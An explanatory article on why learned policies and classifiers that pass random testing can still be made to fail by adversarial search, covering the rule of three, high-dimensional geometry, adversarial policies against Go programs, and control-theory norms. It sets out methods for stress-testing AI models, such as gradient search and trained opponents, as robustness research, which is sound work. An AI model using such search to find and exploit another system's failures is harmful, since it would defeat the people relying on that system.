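# Why policies that pass ordinary testing can still be made to fail, and how adversarial search finds the failures

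## What running a policy many times can and cannot show

A policy is the rule by which a robot, a game-playing program or any other controller chooses its actions. Today it is often a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs its next action. Engineers usually judge a policy by running it many times under ordinary conditions and counting how often it fails. In adversarial search, an algorithm or a person deliberately picks conditions to make the policy fail. A policy can do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second, and both results can be correct.

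A policy might control a four-legged robot that has to walk across a floor while somebody pushes it. Many times a second, the policy receives readings such as body tilt and joint angles, and sends back a target position for each joint. One run from start to end, say twenty seconds of walking, is a rollout, or episode. A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that affects the rollout, such as a push, an error in the tilt sensor, a wet patch of floor or the robot's starting pose. The tester decides in advance what counts as a failure. For this kind of robot, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, count a fall or a collision of the robot's base, where most of its weight and its sensors are.

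Online testing means running the policy in its environment, simulated or real, under conditions that were not chosen to make it fail. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot policies, describes a typical routine in which an operator resets and randomises the scene before every rollout, and each rollout counts as one independent success or failure. The result is a success rate. A thousand rollouts without a fall all but rule out a fall rate of one in a hundred, because a policy that fell that often would have only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of completing them all. The closer two policies' success rates are, the more trials it takes to tell them apart. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy.

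### Average-case and worst-case performance

Write w for everything that disturbs the robot in one rollout: the whole sequence of pushes, with their sizes, directions and timing, and whatever else varies. Let f(w) be 1 if the policy fails under w and 0 if it does not. In a test, w comes from some probability distribution P, which the tester sets by deciding how to randomise the scene. Average-case failure is the expectation

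p = E[f(w)], with w drawn from P,

or in plain terms the long-run share of rollouts that end in a fall. Worst-case failure is

max f(w), over all w in W,

where W is the disturbance set, meaning all the disturbances open to an adversary, with limits on their size and on how fast they may change.

Since f is always 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 if W contains even one disturbance that makes the robot fall. The failure region is the part of W on which the policy fails. If testing and attack cover the same disturbances, p is the probability that P assigns to this region, while the maximum depends only on whether the region is empty. So p can be very close to 0 when the maximum is 1. Suppose the robot is pushed once a second for twenty seconds, each time from one of eight directions chosen at random, and exactly one sequence of pushes makes it fall. There are 8²⁰ sequences, a little over 10¹⁸, so the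 average failure rate is below one in a billion billion, while the worst-case failure is 1. No feasible number of random rollouts is likely to include that sequence, but somebody who knew it could make the robot fall every time.

The same w often leads to a fall on one run and not on the next, because the environment or the policy is partly random. In that case, f(w) is the probability of failure given w. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sets up the problem this way, with starting conditions that the tester can choose and other randomness that the tester can neither see nor control. Both definitions still apply, but the maximum is now the failure probability under the worst condition in the set.

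Most robot evaluation measures average performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), for instance, treats evaluation entirely as estimating a mean over environments drawn independently from one distribution. A policy with a good mean can still do very badly in particular cases. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues found agents that matched humans on average at navigating mazes but never reached the goal in some surprisingly simple ones.

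The worst case has no meaning until somebody states W. With no limits, every walking robot fails. Shi and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-newton force on a 50-kilogram robot, some twenty times its weight, from which nobody would learn anything. Their own limits for the stronger of two controllers were modest:

- commanded speeds of at most 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and turning rates of at most 0.5 radians per second;
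- errors of at most 3° in the robot's estimate of its own orientation;
- forces of at most 15 newtons on the feet;
- no change in any of these by more than a tenth of its maximum in one time step of 0.02 seconds.

Whether a policy counts as robust depends on these limits. With the orientation error limited to 2°, the attack did not make this robot fall, but at 3° it did, both in simulation and on the real machine. Anyone who reports that a policy is robust or fragile therefore has to state W, the set of disturbances allowed. Critics of an adversarial result can also question the choice of W by arguing that the disturbance that caused the failure would never occur. This objection is strong when the limits are guesses, but it is weaker here because Shi and colleagues measured the real robot's orientation error on a flat indoor floor and found peaks of almost 3°.

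### The rule of three

Suppose the robot completes n rollouts and never falls. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate p may not be, and a simple calculation limits how large it can plausibly be. If the rollouts are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

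For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

When a policy has no failures in a test, the rule of three estimates the 95% upper limit on its failure rate as 3 divided by the number of trials. A policy with a higher failure rate would pass every trial less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 clean rollouts the rule gives 0.3%, and the exact limit is 0.299%. The approximation is rougher for small tests. For 20 trials with no events, the rule gives 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, calculates an exact limit of 13.9% in one of its own tests. *Physical AI* uses the stricter two-sided convention, which allows a 2.5% chance of setting the limit too low instead of 5%. It reports a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials, which means a robot with that record could still fail about one time in six.

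The 95% describes the method's reliability. Whatever the true failure rate, a tester who always computes the bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of tests. This is different from the probability that this robot's failure rate is below 0.3%, which would depend on what else the tester knows about the robot.

The rule became well known through medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented it to surgeons who were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths. The paper credited the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper was titled "If nothing goes wrong, is everything alright?" Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

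The rule also gives the number of trials that a claim requires. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean trials, and Kaur (2026) applies this figure to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Kaur also shows how quickly a clean record weakens as evidence when failures are rare. If 520 trials come out clean, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall only to 0.77 times their previous value, where a factor of 1 would mean no evidence. By the same arithmetic, a tester needs about 3/p rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, where p is the failure rate. For a simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues studied, this was more than 300,000 rollouts, which is more than its training had taken.

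Cars are the best-known case. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial, the chance R of completing one without a death is 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the number of failure-free miles for a confidence level C is

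n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At C = 0.95 this comes to 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

The figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise it to roughly 435 million miles by the same binomial reasoning. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles. Testing for less severe events is feasible. Reported injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, so bounding their rate takes about 4 million injury-free miles.

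Some safety researchers find the set-up artificial. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, points out that nobody would develop a car without taking abundant precautions first, and favors calculating how much the clean miles add to the confidence that people already had. This is a fair correction, and it can reduce the mileage needed. But the case for safety then relies more on the earlier evidence, and the message concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

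### What the bound assumes

The derivation multiplied (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if the rollouts are independent. Robot trials may well not be. *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as sources of correlation. Suppose a laboratory reports 1,000 clean rollouts, made up of 100 near-identical repeats of each of ten scenes. If the scene determines the outcome, the laboratory effectively has ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate across scenes is about 26% instead of 0.3%.

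Every trial in the count must also come from the policy that will go into use, since retraining the network produces a different policy with its own failure region. The same survey notes that changing the control rate or the length of the observation history also alters the system under evaluation. If a car receives a software update after 200 million clean miles, those miles do not automatically count as evidence that the updated version is safe.

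Above all, the conditions in use must come from P, the distribution that produced the test. A member of the same mailing list read from the RAND graph how far driverless cars would have to drive to match the human crash rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) added the missing condition that the miles must fall "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of the human drivers. For example, a million miles on dry suburban roads support a claim only about driving on such roads.

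If use departs from P so that the conditions in the failure region become K times as common as they were in the test, the failure rate rises K-fold, and a test without a failure can support a bound no tighter than 3K/n. After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, that bound is 3% for K = 10. For K = 333 it is about 100%, so it rules nothing out. A tester who knows exactly how the two distributions differ can correct for this by weighting each test outcome by how much more or less likely its conditions are in use than in the test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this for 4,961 logged sessions from a collection called SWE-Chat. The test deliberately oversamples long sessions, and the correction still yields a valid bound for the original mix.

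Such a correction doesn't help against an adversary, which looks for the failure region and stays there instead of drawing w from P or a neighbouring distribution. In the example with eight directions, an adversary who knows the bad sequence raises its frequency from less than one in a billion billion to every rollout, so K exceeds 10¹⁸. The rule of three bounds the probability of the failure region under P, not how often the policy fails when somebody else chooses the conditions. A walking robot could therefore survive 1,000 trials of random pushes and then fall every time to a trained adversary with the same limit on force.

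### Opponents, coincidences and changed conditions

The average would be enough if a policy met only ordinary conditions and its failures did little harm. In several situations it is not enough, and the figure needed instead depends on the situation.

A hostile opponent is the clearest case. Someone who wants the policy to fail can study it, or play against it until something works, and then repeat what worked. Games have such opponents by design, and cars can acquire them. Kalra and Paddock name crashes caused by cyberattacks as a new risk that autonomous vehicles might bring. Against an opponent, the relevant quantity is the maximum over W, where W is the set of moves or interferences the opponent can carry out. The rarity of a failing move under P protects the policy only to the extent that it makes the move harder to discover.

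When failures come from rare coincidences rather than an adversary, the average p remains the right measure of how often things go wrong. But p may be too small to measure and still too large to accept. A fleet of robots that makes 10,000 walks a day would fall 30 times a day at a failure rate of 0.3%, which 1,000 clean rollouts cannot rule out. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Its cars must fail less than once in 100 million miles, and by the rule of three it would take 300 million clean miles to show that they do. Coincidences are also hard to foresee. The stronger controller in Shi and colleagues' study withstood attacks through the commands alone, the orientation estimate alone and forces alone, but failed under every combination of them. They argue that well-developed controllers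 in the field also tend to fail when several factors coincide. Adversarial search can find such a coincidence, but somebody still has to work out how probable it is. Uesato and colleagues therefore keep their adversary inside the distribution on which the agent trained, so that everything it finds could have turned up in an ordinary test.

Policies can also fail because operating conditions change, in which case nobody is hostile and the failures need not be rare. When a robot that learned to walk on concrete is moved to a polished floor, its policy and failure region stay the same, but disturbances that once had almost no probability now occur every hour. The original test may also have been skewed from the start, a possibility Ruderman and colleagues examined with their mazes. If the new conditions are known, it is sensible to test again under them, or to reweight the old results if these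 cover the new conditions well enough. If they are not known, the average under P is the wrong measure and the average under the future distribution is unavailable. The tester can still make W wide enough to include conditions that might plausibly occur, search it, and treat each failure as a condition in which the policy should not yet be used.

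## Why rare failures can be close by and easy to find

In the earlier example of the pushed robot, only one sequence of pushes out of 8²⁰ caused a fall. An adversary can often find such a rare failure much faster than random testing would, for three reasons. It can learn from runs that did not fail. The failure can be a short distance from ordinary conditions even if random noise almost never produces it. And training may never have produced the situations in which the policy fails.

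### Search in place of chance

Suppose a rollout depends on 20 on-or-off conditions, such as a wet floor, a heavy load or a dead camera, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations makes the robot fall. A tester who draws combinations at random needs about a million runs on average to see the fall, and about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Now suppose the tester also records how far the robot's body tilted in each run, and the tilt grows a little with every condition that matches the fatal combination. The tester runs one combination, changes the first condition and runs it again, then keeps the new setting if the tilt grew and restores the old one if it shrank. Repeating this for every condition takes about 20 runs, while random testing takes about fifty thousand times as many.

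The tester saves runs only because the score is graded. If the tester learns only whether the robot fell, a run without a fall rules out one combination and gives no information about the others. Trying the combinations without repeats then takes about 524,000 runs on average, and no other order does better unless the tester already knows that some combinations are more likely to make the robot fall.

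Real cases tend to fall between these extremes because conditions interact. A wet floor may not affect the tilt until the robot also carries a load. If the tilt grows only when every switch in a group is right, and the tester knows the groups, then groups of two take at most 31 runs and groups of five at most 125. A single group of twenty can take the full million. A search that accepts only improvements can also miss the failure, because it stops at any combination where every single flip reduces the tilt, even if a different combination would make the robot fall.

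An adversary with access to a neural network's internals doesn't have to change one input at a time, because a single computation gives the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which are simpler than policies because they turn one input into one answer. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares gradient search with random changes on networks that tell two kinds of object apart in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. The median network classified 95.8% of test images correctly. For about 90% of the images, gradient search found a small change that flipped the answer. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to twice as large as the adversarial one. At least one of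 the 2,000 flipped the answer for only 0.17% of the images. When the random changes were up to ten times as large as the adversarial one, this rose to 41%.

### Distance in many dimensions

To explain why a small chosen change can cause a failure when a larger random one does not, we can describe everything that disturbs a rollout as one list of d numbers. If a robot is subject to ten disturbances, such as sensor errors and forces, at each time step, a twenty-second walk with 50 time steps per second has d = 10,000. We assume the numbers are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation s, and that the policy fails with probability m under this noise.

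The simplest failure region is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. The policy then fails whenever a weighted sum of the disturbances, u·w, reaches some threshold a, where the squares of the weights u add up to 1. Such a sum is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, however large d is. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

m = 1 − Φ(a/s), and so a = s Φ⁻¹(1 − m).

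The threshold a is also the distance from the undisturbed rollout to the nearest failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, this distance is 4.75s. A typical noise list has length s√d, or 100s, where length is the square root of the summed squares. The nearest failure is therefore about 21 times closer to the undisturbed rollout than a typical random disturbance is, even though random disturbances almost never cause a failure.

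Random noise is spread over 10,000 directions, so only about s of its length falls along the harmful one. An adversary can put the whole disturbance into that direction. If all 10,000 numbers in the disturbance contribute equally, as they might when small sideways forces add up over time, changing each by less than a twentieth of its ordinary variation is enough to cause a failure. If the harmful direction involves just one number, that number has to change by 4.75s, which may be more than the disturbance limits allow.

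Making failures rarer moves the nearest one away only slowly:

| Failure rate under noise | Distance to nearest failure | Share of typical noise length (d = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33s | 2.3% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75s | 4.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00s | 6.0% |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03s | 7.0% |

Going from one failure in a million to one in a trillion adds only about half to the distance an adversary has to cover.

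Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) illustrate the role of dimension in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. At an error rate of 1% and a noise level of 0.1, the half-space formula puts the nearest error 0.23 away. With three inputs, typical noise has length 0.17, which is less than that distance. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) had already derived the same √d relation for curved boundaries, if the curvature is small.

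Ford and colleagues tested the formula on real networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network erred 1% of the time, then used gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the half-space prediction, both on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The match was looser for single images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance for one particular wrong label was 0.246 and the search found that label at 0.189, but it found a different wrong label at only 0.024. Gradient search may miss the closest error, so the true distances may be smaller.

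### Failure regions of other shapes

A theorem from the 1970s, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, covers failure regions of every shape. If the region has probability m under the noise, then the share of noisy inputs within distance r of it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + r/s).

A half-space attains this minimum, so no other shape with the same failure rate puts noisy inputs farther from failure. When r = s Φ⁻¹(1 − m), the two terms in the bracket cancel and the formula gives one half. So if the failure rate is one in a million, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within 4.75s of a failure, and at least 999,999 in a million lie within 9.5s.

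The result concerns noisy inputs, and the undisturbed input may be much further from failure. Suppose a policy fails exactly when the length of the disturbance exceeds a threshold. With d = 10,000 and a failure rate of one in a million, that threshold is about 103.4s. A typical noisy input is only 3.4s short of it, as the theorem requires. But an adversary who starts from the undisturbed rollout and can add a disturbance of length at most 50s can never cause a failure. The theorem also doesn't apply to a policy that never fails under the noise, and it doesn't show how to find the failures it implies. Its standard form covers only independent Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, extended it to correlated noise and to other measures of size, including the largest change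 in any single number.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task in which a similar theorem applies to the clean inputs themselves. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, it made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere. The rule of three therefore bounds its error rate on each sphere at about 3 in 10 million. Yet a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For an error rate m in n dimensions, the theorem limits the average distance to roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, which is 0.23 when the error rate is 1 in 10 million. The random test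 could have drawn any of the errors the search found. In trials with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

A simpler network that Gilmer and colleagues tried on this task shows how such errors can arise. In effect, it squared each coordinate of a point (after a rotation), multiplied each square by a learned coefficient and compared the total with 1. It is right on every point only if all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, most of the coefficients lay outside that range, but 20 million random tests produced no error. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the total depends on the average coefficient, which was about right. An adversary can move the point towards a coordinate whose coefficient is wrong.

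### How far geometry explains real failures

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem did not apply to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical error region that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. So the geometry of the digits would have allowed a network about five times as robust at a similar error rate.

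Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate this kind of limit from samples of real data. Prescott and colleagues later refined the estimate for CIFAR-10, for an adversary that can change each number in an image by up to 8/255 of its range. They calculated that the arrangement of the data would allow even an imperfect classifier to withstand this adversary on more than 93% of images. No known classifier came close, so they concluded that the data's geometry is not the main cause of the weakness. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier exists if each class occupies its own small region, well separated from the others, but their proof gives no general method for finding it.

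These objections count against the idea that a few errors on clean data make nearby failures inevitable. They don't apply to the link that Ford and colleagues measured between errors under added noise and distance to the nearest failure. Ford and colleagues did report an exception to that link, a digit classifier that became more robust to small changes after training on adversarial examples but did no better under noise.

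Researchers also dispute whether the nearby failures are realistic. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled visual task and found adversarial errors almost everywhere, whereas ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between the classes. When they restricted the adversary to inputs the task could produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. On the spheres, however, the errors remained under the same restriction. Limiting a disturbance set to what is physically possible may therefore remove many failures, but not necessarily all of them.

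The newest evidence supports the role of dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four resolutions. Each class of picture occupied such a small volume that theorems on the inevitability of adversarial examples gave no usable prediction. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose. For one network that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels. But the larger pictures contain 39 times as many values, so the total distance to the nearest failures the attack found roughly doubled, even though the change was less visible in each pixel. The researchers leave open whether the data or the design of neural networks is responsible.

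There is less evidence for policies. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat simulated wrestling robots. The opponents could vary 24 joint-position numbers when the robots had humanoid bodies and 15 when they had four-legged bodies, and they won much less often with the four-legged bodies. This fits the geometric account, but a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

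### What training leaves out

Geometry relates the size of a failure region to its distance, but the policy fails there partly because of how it learned. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm runs the policy, records the rewards and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The adjustments depend only on situations that occurred in those runs. In any other situation, the network still outputs an action, but the algorithm has never used a reward from that situation to correct it.

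Engineers widen the range of training situations through domain randomisation, which randomly varies physics, noise and pushes. This can leave out more than the stated limits suggest. Suppose training adds an independent random error with standard deviation s to the robot's tilt reading at each of 1,000 time steps. Single errors of half s are common, but training practically never produces a constant error of half s, such as a badly mounted sensor would cause. The average of 1,000 independent errors has a standard deviation of s/√1,000, or 0.032s, so an average of 0.5s is almost 16 standard deviations out and has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶. A thousand times more training would not make such an average likely. An engineer who thinks of the badly mounted sensor can add a constant offset to the randomisation, but training would still miss errors that rise and fall in time with the robot's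 strides.

Training on random variation mainly protects a model against the same kind of variation. When Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy photographs, its accuracy on such photographs rose from 40% to 68%, but its accuracy in simulated fog fell from 60% to 54%. It is less clear whether training on noise also protects against adversarial search. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy. Both groups concluded that training on adversarial examples protects better.

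A rare failure can persist even when the dangerous situation occurs in training. A million random training runs with the 20 switches have about a 61% chance of including the fatal combination at least once. But training usually maximises average reward, and preventing that one fall would raise the average success rate by only one in a million, so a tiny improvement elsewhere can outweigh it. Gilmer and colleagues saw such a trade-off when they started their simpler network from a perfect solution and continued to train it. The average loss, the penalty that training minimises, went down while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps a search could find errors again. More data solved the problem in this simple task. The same kind of network learned a perfect boundary when trained from scratch on 50 million points instead of one million, but a walking robot or a game has far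 more situations to cover.

Some evidence suggests that the weaknesses come from what policies share rather than from quirks of a single network. Ruderman and colleagues found that mazes where one of their agents failed also caused others to fail, including agents with very different architectures. Shared training conditions would explain this, although a shared learning method might also contribute.

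In games, many policies learn through self-play, playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so they mostly see positions that arise when both sides play similarly. Suppose that beating a policy takes five unusual moves in a row, and that a copy makes each of them 1% of the time. The full sequence comes up once in 10 billion attempts. If further training makes the copies more consistent, so that they make each unusual move only 0.1% of the time, the sequence comes up once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The extra training has then made self-play less likely to reach the weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found such weaknesses in Go programs, and argue in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that self-play tends to remove the exploits that are easy to discover. Self-play also doesn't necessarily settle on an unbeatable strategy in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors,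 where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

An unfamiliar situation is usually not enough to make a policy fail. Gleave and colleagues also tested a humanoid runner that had learned through self-play to get past a blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of matches, though the runner had never trained against anything like them. A blocker trained by ordinary self-play won 47%, and one trained against this particular runner won 86% without standing up. In a penalty-kick game, random and motionless opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. But in most of the games, the policies coped with opponents that were merely unfamiliar, and it took a search to find behaviour that defeated them.

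## What control theory shows about noise and worst-case disturbances

In a linear system, doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and the effects of separate disturbances add up. Real robots are only roughly linear, but engineers can solve linear systems exactly, so they can calculate both the average and the worst case without running a test or a search.

### How small pushes add up

Suppose a robot never corrects its sideways position, and at every time step a push shifts it a distance e to the left or right. If the directions are random and independent, most of the pushes cancel out. After T pushes, the root-mean-square (RMS) displacement, which is the square root of the average squared displacement, is e√T. If all the pushes go the same way, the displacement is eT. A twenty-second walk with 50 time steps per second has T = 1,000, so pushes of 1 millimetre typically move the robot about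 3 centimetres if they are random, but 1 metre if they are aligned. Random pushes would need a million time steps, or more than five hours, to produce a typical displacement of 1 metre. This is a physical case of the half-space calculation in the previous section, because the displacement is a sum in which every disturbance has equal weight.

A policy that corrects its position limits both figures. If it removes 1% of the displacement at each step, then

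xₜ₊₁ = 0.99xₜ + wₜ,

where x is the displacement and w the push. In the long run, random pushes of size e give an RMS displacement of e/√(1 − 0.99²), or 7.1e, while aligned pushes give e/(1 − 0.99), or 100e. With a 10% correction the figures are 2.3e and 10e. Stronger correction therefore reduces the worst case much more than the average.

A constant push does the most damage here, but many systems are more sensitive to a particular rhythm. Take a weight on a spring with a little friction:

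x″ + 0.1x′ + x = w.

Here x is the position, x′ the velocity, x″ the acceleration and w an outside force. Left alone, the weight swings at about 1 radian per second, or one full swing every 6.3 seconds. A force that varies as a sine wave with frequency ω produces a swing of the same frequency, and the ratio of their sizes is

|G(ω)| = 1/√((1 − ω²)² + 0.01ω²).

The ratio is 1 for a very slow force and about 0.01 for a force at 10 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, the stiffness and inertia terms cancel, so only friction limits the motion and the ratio is 10.

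Two forces with the same RMS size of 1 can produce very different outputs. The first is random noise with its power spread evenly over frequencies up to 10 radians per second. Its output power is the average of |G(ω)|² over that range, 1.57, so its RMS output is about 1.25. The second is a sine wave at ω = 1, and its RMS output is about 10. The sine wave produces more output because all its power is at the resonance, while only about 1% of the noise's power is close enough to be strongly amplified. Under the sine wave, the swing grows gradually, reaching 63% of its final size after 20 seconds and 95% after a minute.

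The gap depends on the noise's bandwidth and on the friction. If the same noise power is spread over frequencies up to 100 radians per second, the output falls to 0.4, while the sine wave still produces 10. If the friction coefficient instead drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the average response to the original noise roughly triples, to 4, while the worst response, to the sine wave, grows tenfold, to 100. An engineer who tests only with noise would therefore underestimate how much the worst case has deteriorated.

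### The H2 and H-infinity norms

Control engineers summarise these two responses in two numbers. For a system that runs in time steps, with one disturbance and one output, the standard definitions that Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, use come down to

H2 norm = √( (1/2π) ∫ |G(ω)|² dω ), with ω from −π to π,

H-infinity norm = max |G(ω)| over the same frequencies.

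The H2 norm is the RMS amplification over all frequencies. White noise contains every frequency equally, so the H2 norm is also the RMS output when the disturbance is white noise with a variance of 1. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency. For the robot that corrects 1% of its displacement at each step, the H2 norm is 7.1 and the H-infinity norm is 100, as calculated above. When there are several disturbances and outputs, the H2 norm combines all the squared amplifications, while the H-infinity norm is the largest amplification for any direction and frequency of the disturbance.

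The H-infinity norm also limits the response to disturbances that aren't sine waves. If a system starts at rest, the total squared output is never more than the square of the norm times the total squared disturbance. This holds for every disturbance sequence, including one that an adversary adapts as the system runs.

In continuous time the formulas are similar, but the integral runs over all frequencies, and the spring has an H2 norm of 2.24 and an H-infinity norm of 10. Ideal white noise in continuous time has infinite total power, so its size is defined per unit of frequency and can't be matched to the size of a sine wave. The ratio of the two norms, between four and five, therefore doesn't measure how much worse the worst case is than the average. The comparison at equal RMS, 1.25 against 10, avoids this problem.

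Each norm also applies to a particular set of disturbances. The H-infinity norm applies when the total or average squared disturbance is limited, but robot tests often limit the disturbance at each moment, as Shi and colleagues did when they capped the forces on a robot's feet. If the force on the spring may never exceed 1, the worst disturbance pushes at full strength and reverses direction every half-swing, which drives the position to a peak of about 12.7. Engineers use separate methods, known as L1 control, for limits of this kind.

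### Doyle's counterexample

A controller can fail because of outside disturbances, but also because the equations used to design it are slightly wrong. This second problem became prominent through linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard method for designing a controller for a linear system with Gaussian noise. The method uses a quadratic cost, typically the squared deviation from a target plus the squared control effort. If the model is right, no controller has a lower expected long-run average cost than the LQG controller.

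An LQG controller has two parts. A Kalman filter estimates the state of the system by predicting each measurement from the model and then adjusting the estimate in proportion to the prediction error. A feedback rule multiplies this estimate by fixed gains to produce the command. When sensors measure the whole state accurately, the controller needs no filter. Engineers had already proved that a controller without the filter remains stable if the actuator, the motor or other device that carries out the commands, is anywhere from half as strong as the model assumes to arbitrarily stronger. This tolerance is called the gain margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no gain margin is guaranteed once the filter is included.

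His example has two state variables:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v.

The controller receives only the measurement y and sends the command u. The noise w disturbs both states with intensity σ, and v is measurement noise with intensity 1. The number m is the actuator's true strength relative to the model, in which m = 1. Uncontrolled, the state grows without limit. The goal is to minimise the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets the importance of accuracy relative to effort.

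Solving the LQG equations gives a filter gain and a controller gain of the same form:

d = 2 + √(4 + σ), f = 2 + √(4 + q).

The filter adds d times the prediction error to the rate of change of both estimates, and the command is −f times the sum of the estimates. The two states and two estimates together form a system of four variables. *no gain margins lqg* (2017), a blog post that works through the example, derives its characteristic polynomial:

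s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (6 − 2d − 2f + df)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

Deviations die out only if every root of this polynomial has a negative real part, which requires every coefficient to be positive. The actuator strength m appears in just two of them, so stability requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

If q = σ = 60, then d = f = 10, and the inequalities require m to be between 0.92 and 1.01. The remaining stability conditions raise the lower limit to about 0.93. The controller is optimal on average for m = 1, but an actuator just over 1% too strong makes it unstable. With larger gains, the tolerance almost disappears. According to the blog post, when d = f = 10,000, the system is stable if the actuator is one part in a million too weak and unstable if it is one part in a million too strong.

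Adding a small steady push p to x₂ shows where the 1% comes from. The filter's model doesn't include this push, so once the system has settled, each measurement differs from its prediction by p. The filter multiplies this difference by d and the feedback rule multiplies the result by f, which produces a command of dfp, or 100p. An actuator that is 1% too strong adds an extra push of 1% of the command, which is p, just enough to sustain the command. If the actuator is any stronger, the command keeps growing.

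If the controller could measure x₂ as well as x₁, it would not need the filter, and the same feedback gain of 10 would keep the system stable for every m above 0.2. The weakness therefore comes from combining a filter that relies on the model with gains that amplify the model's errors.

Ordinary testing would miss this fault if the simulator uses the model's value of m, because m would then be 1 in every rollout. A short test on the real machine could miss it too. With an actuator 2% too strong, deviations double about every 16 time units. If the unit is a second, a twenty-second run might look normal, because noise also moves the system.

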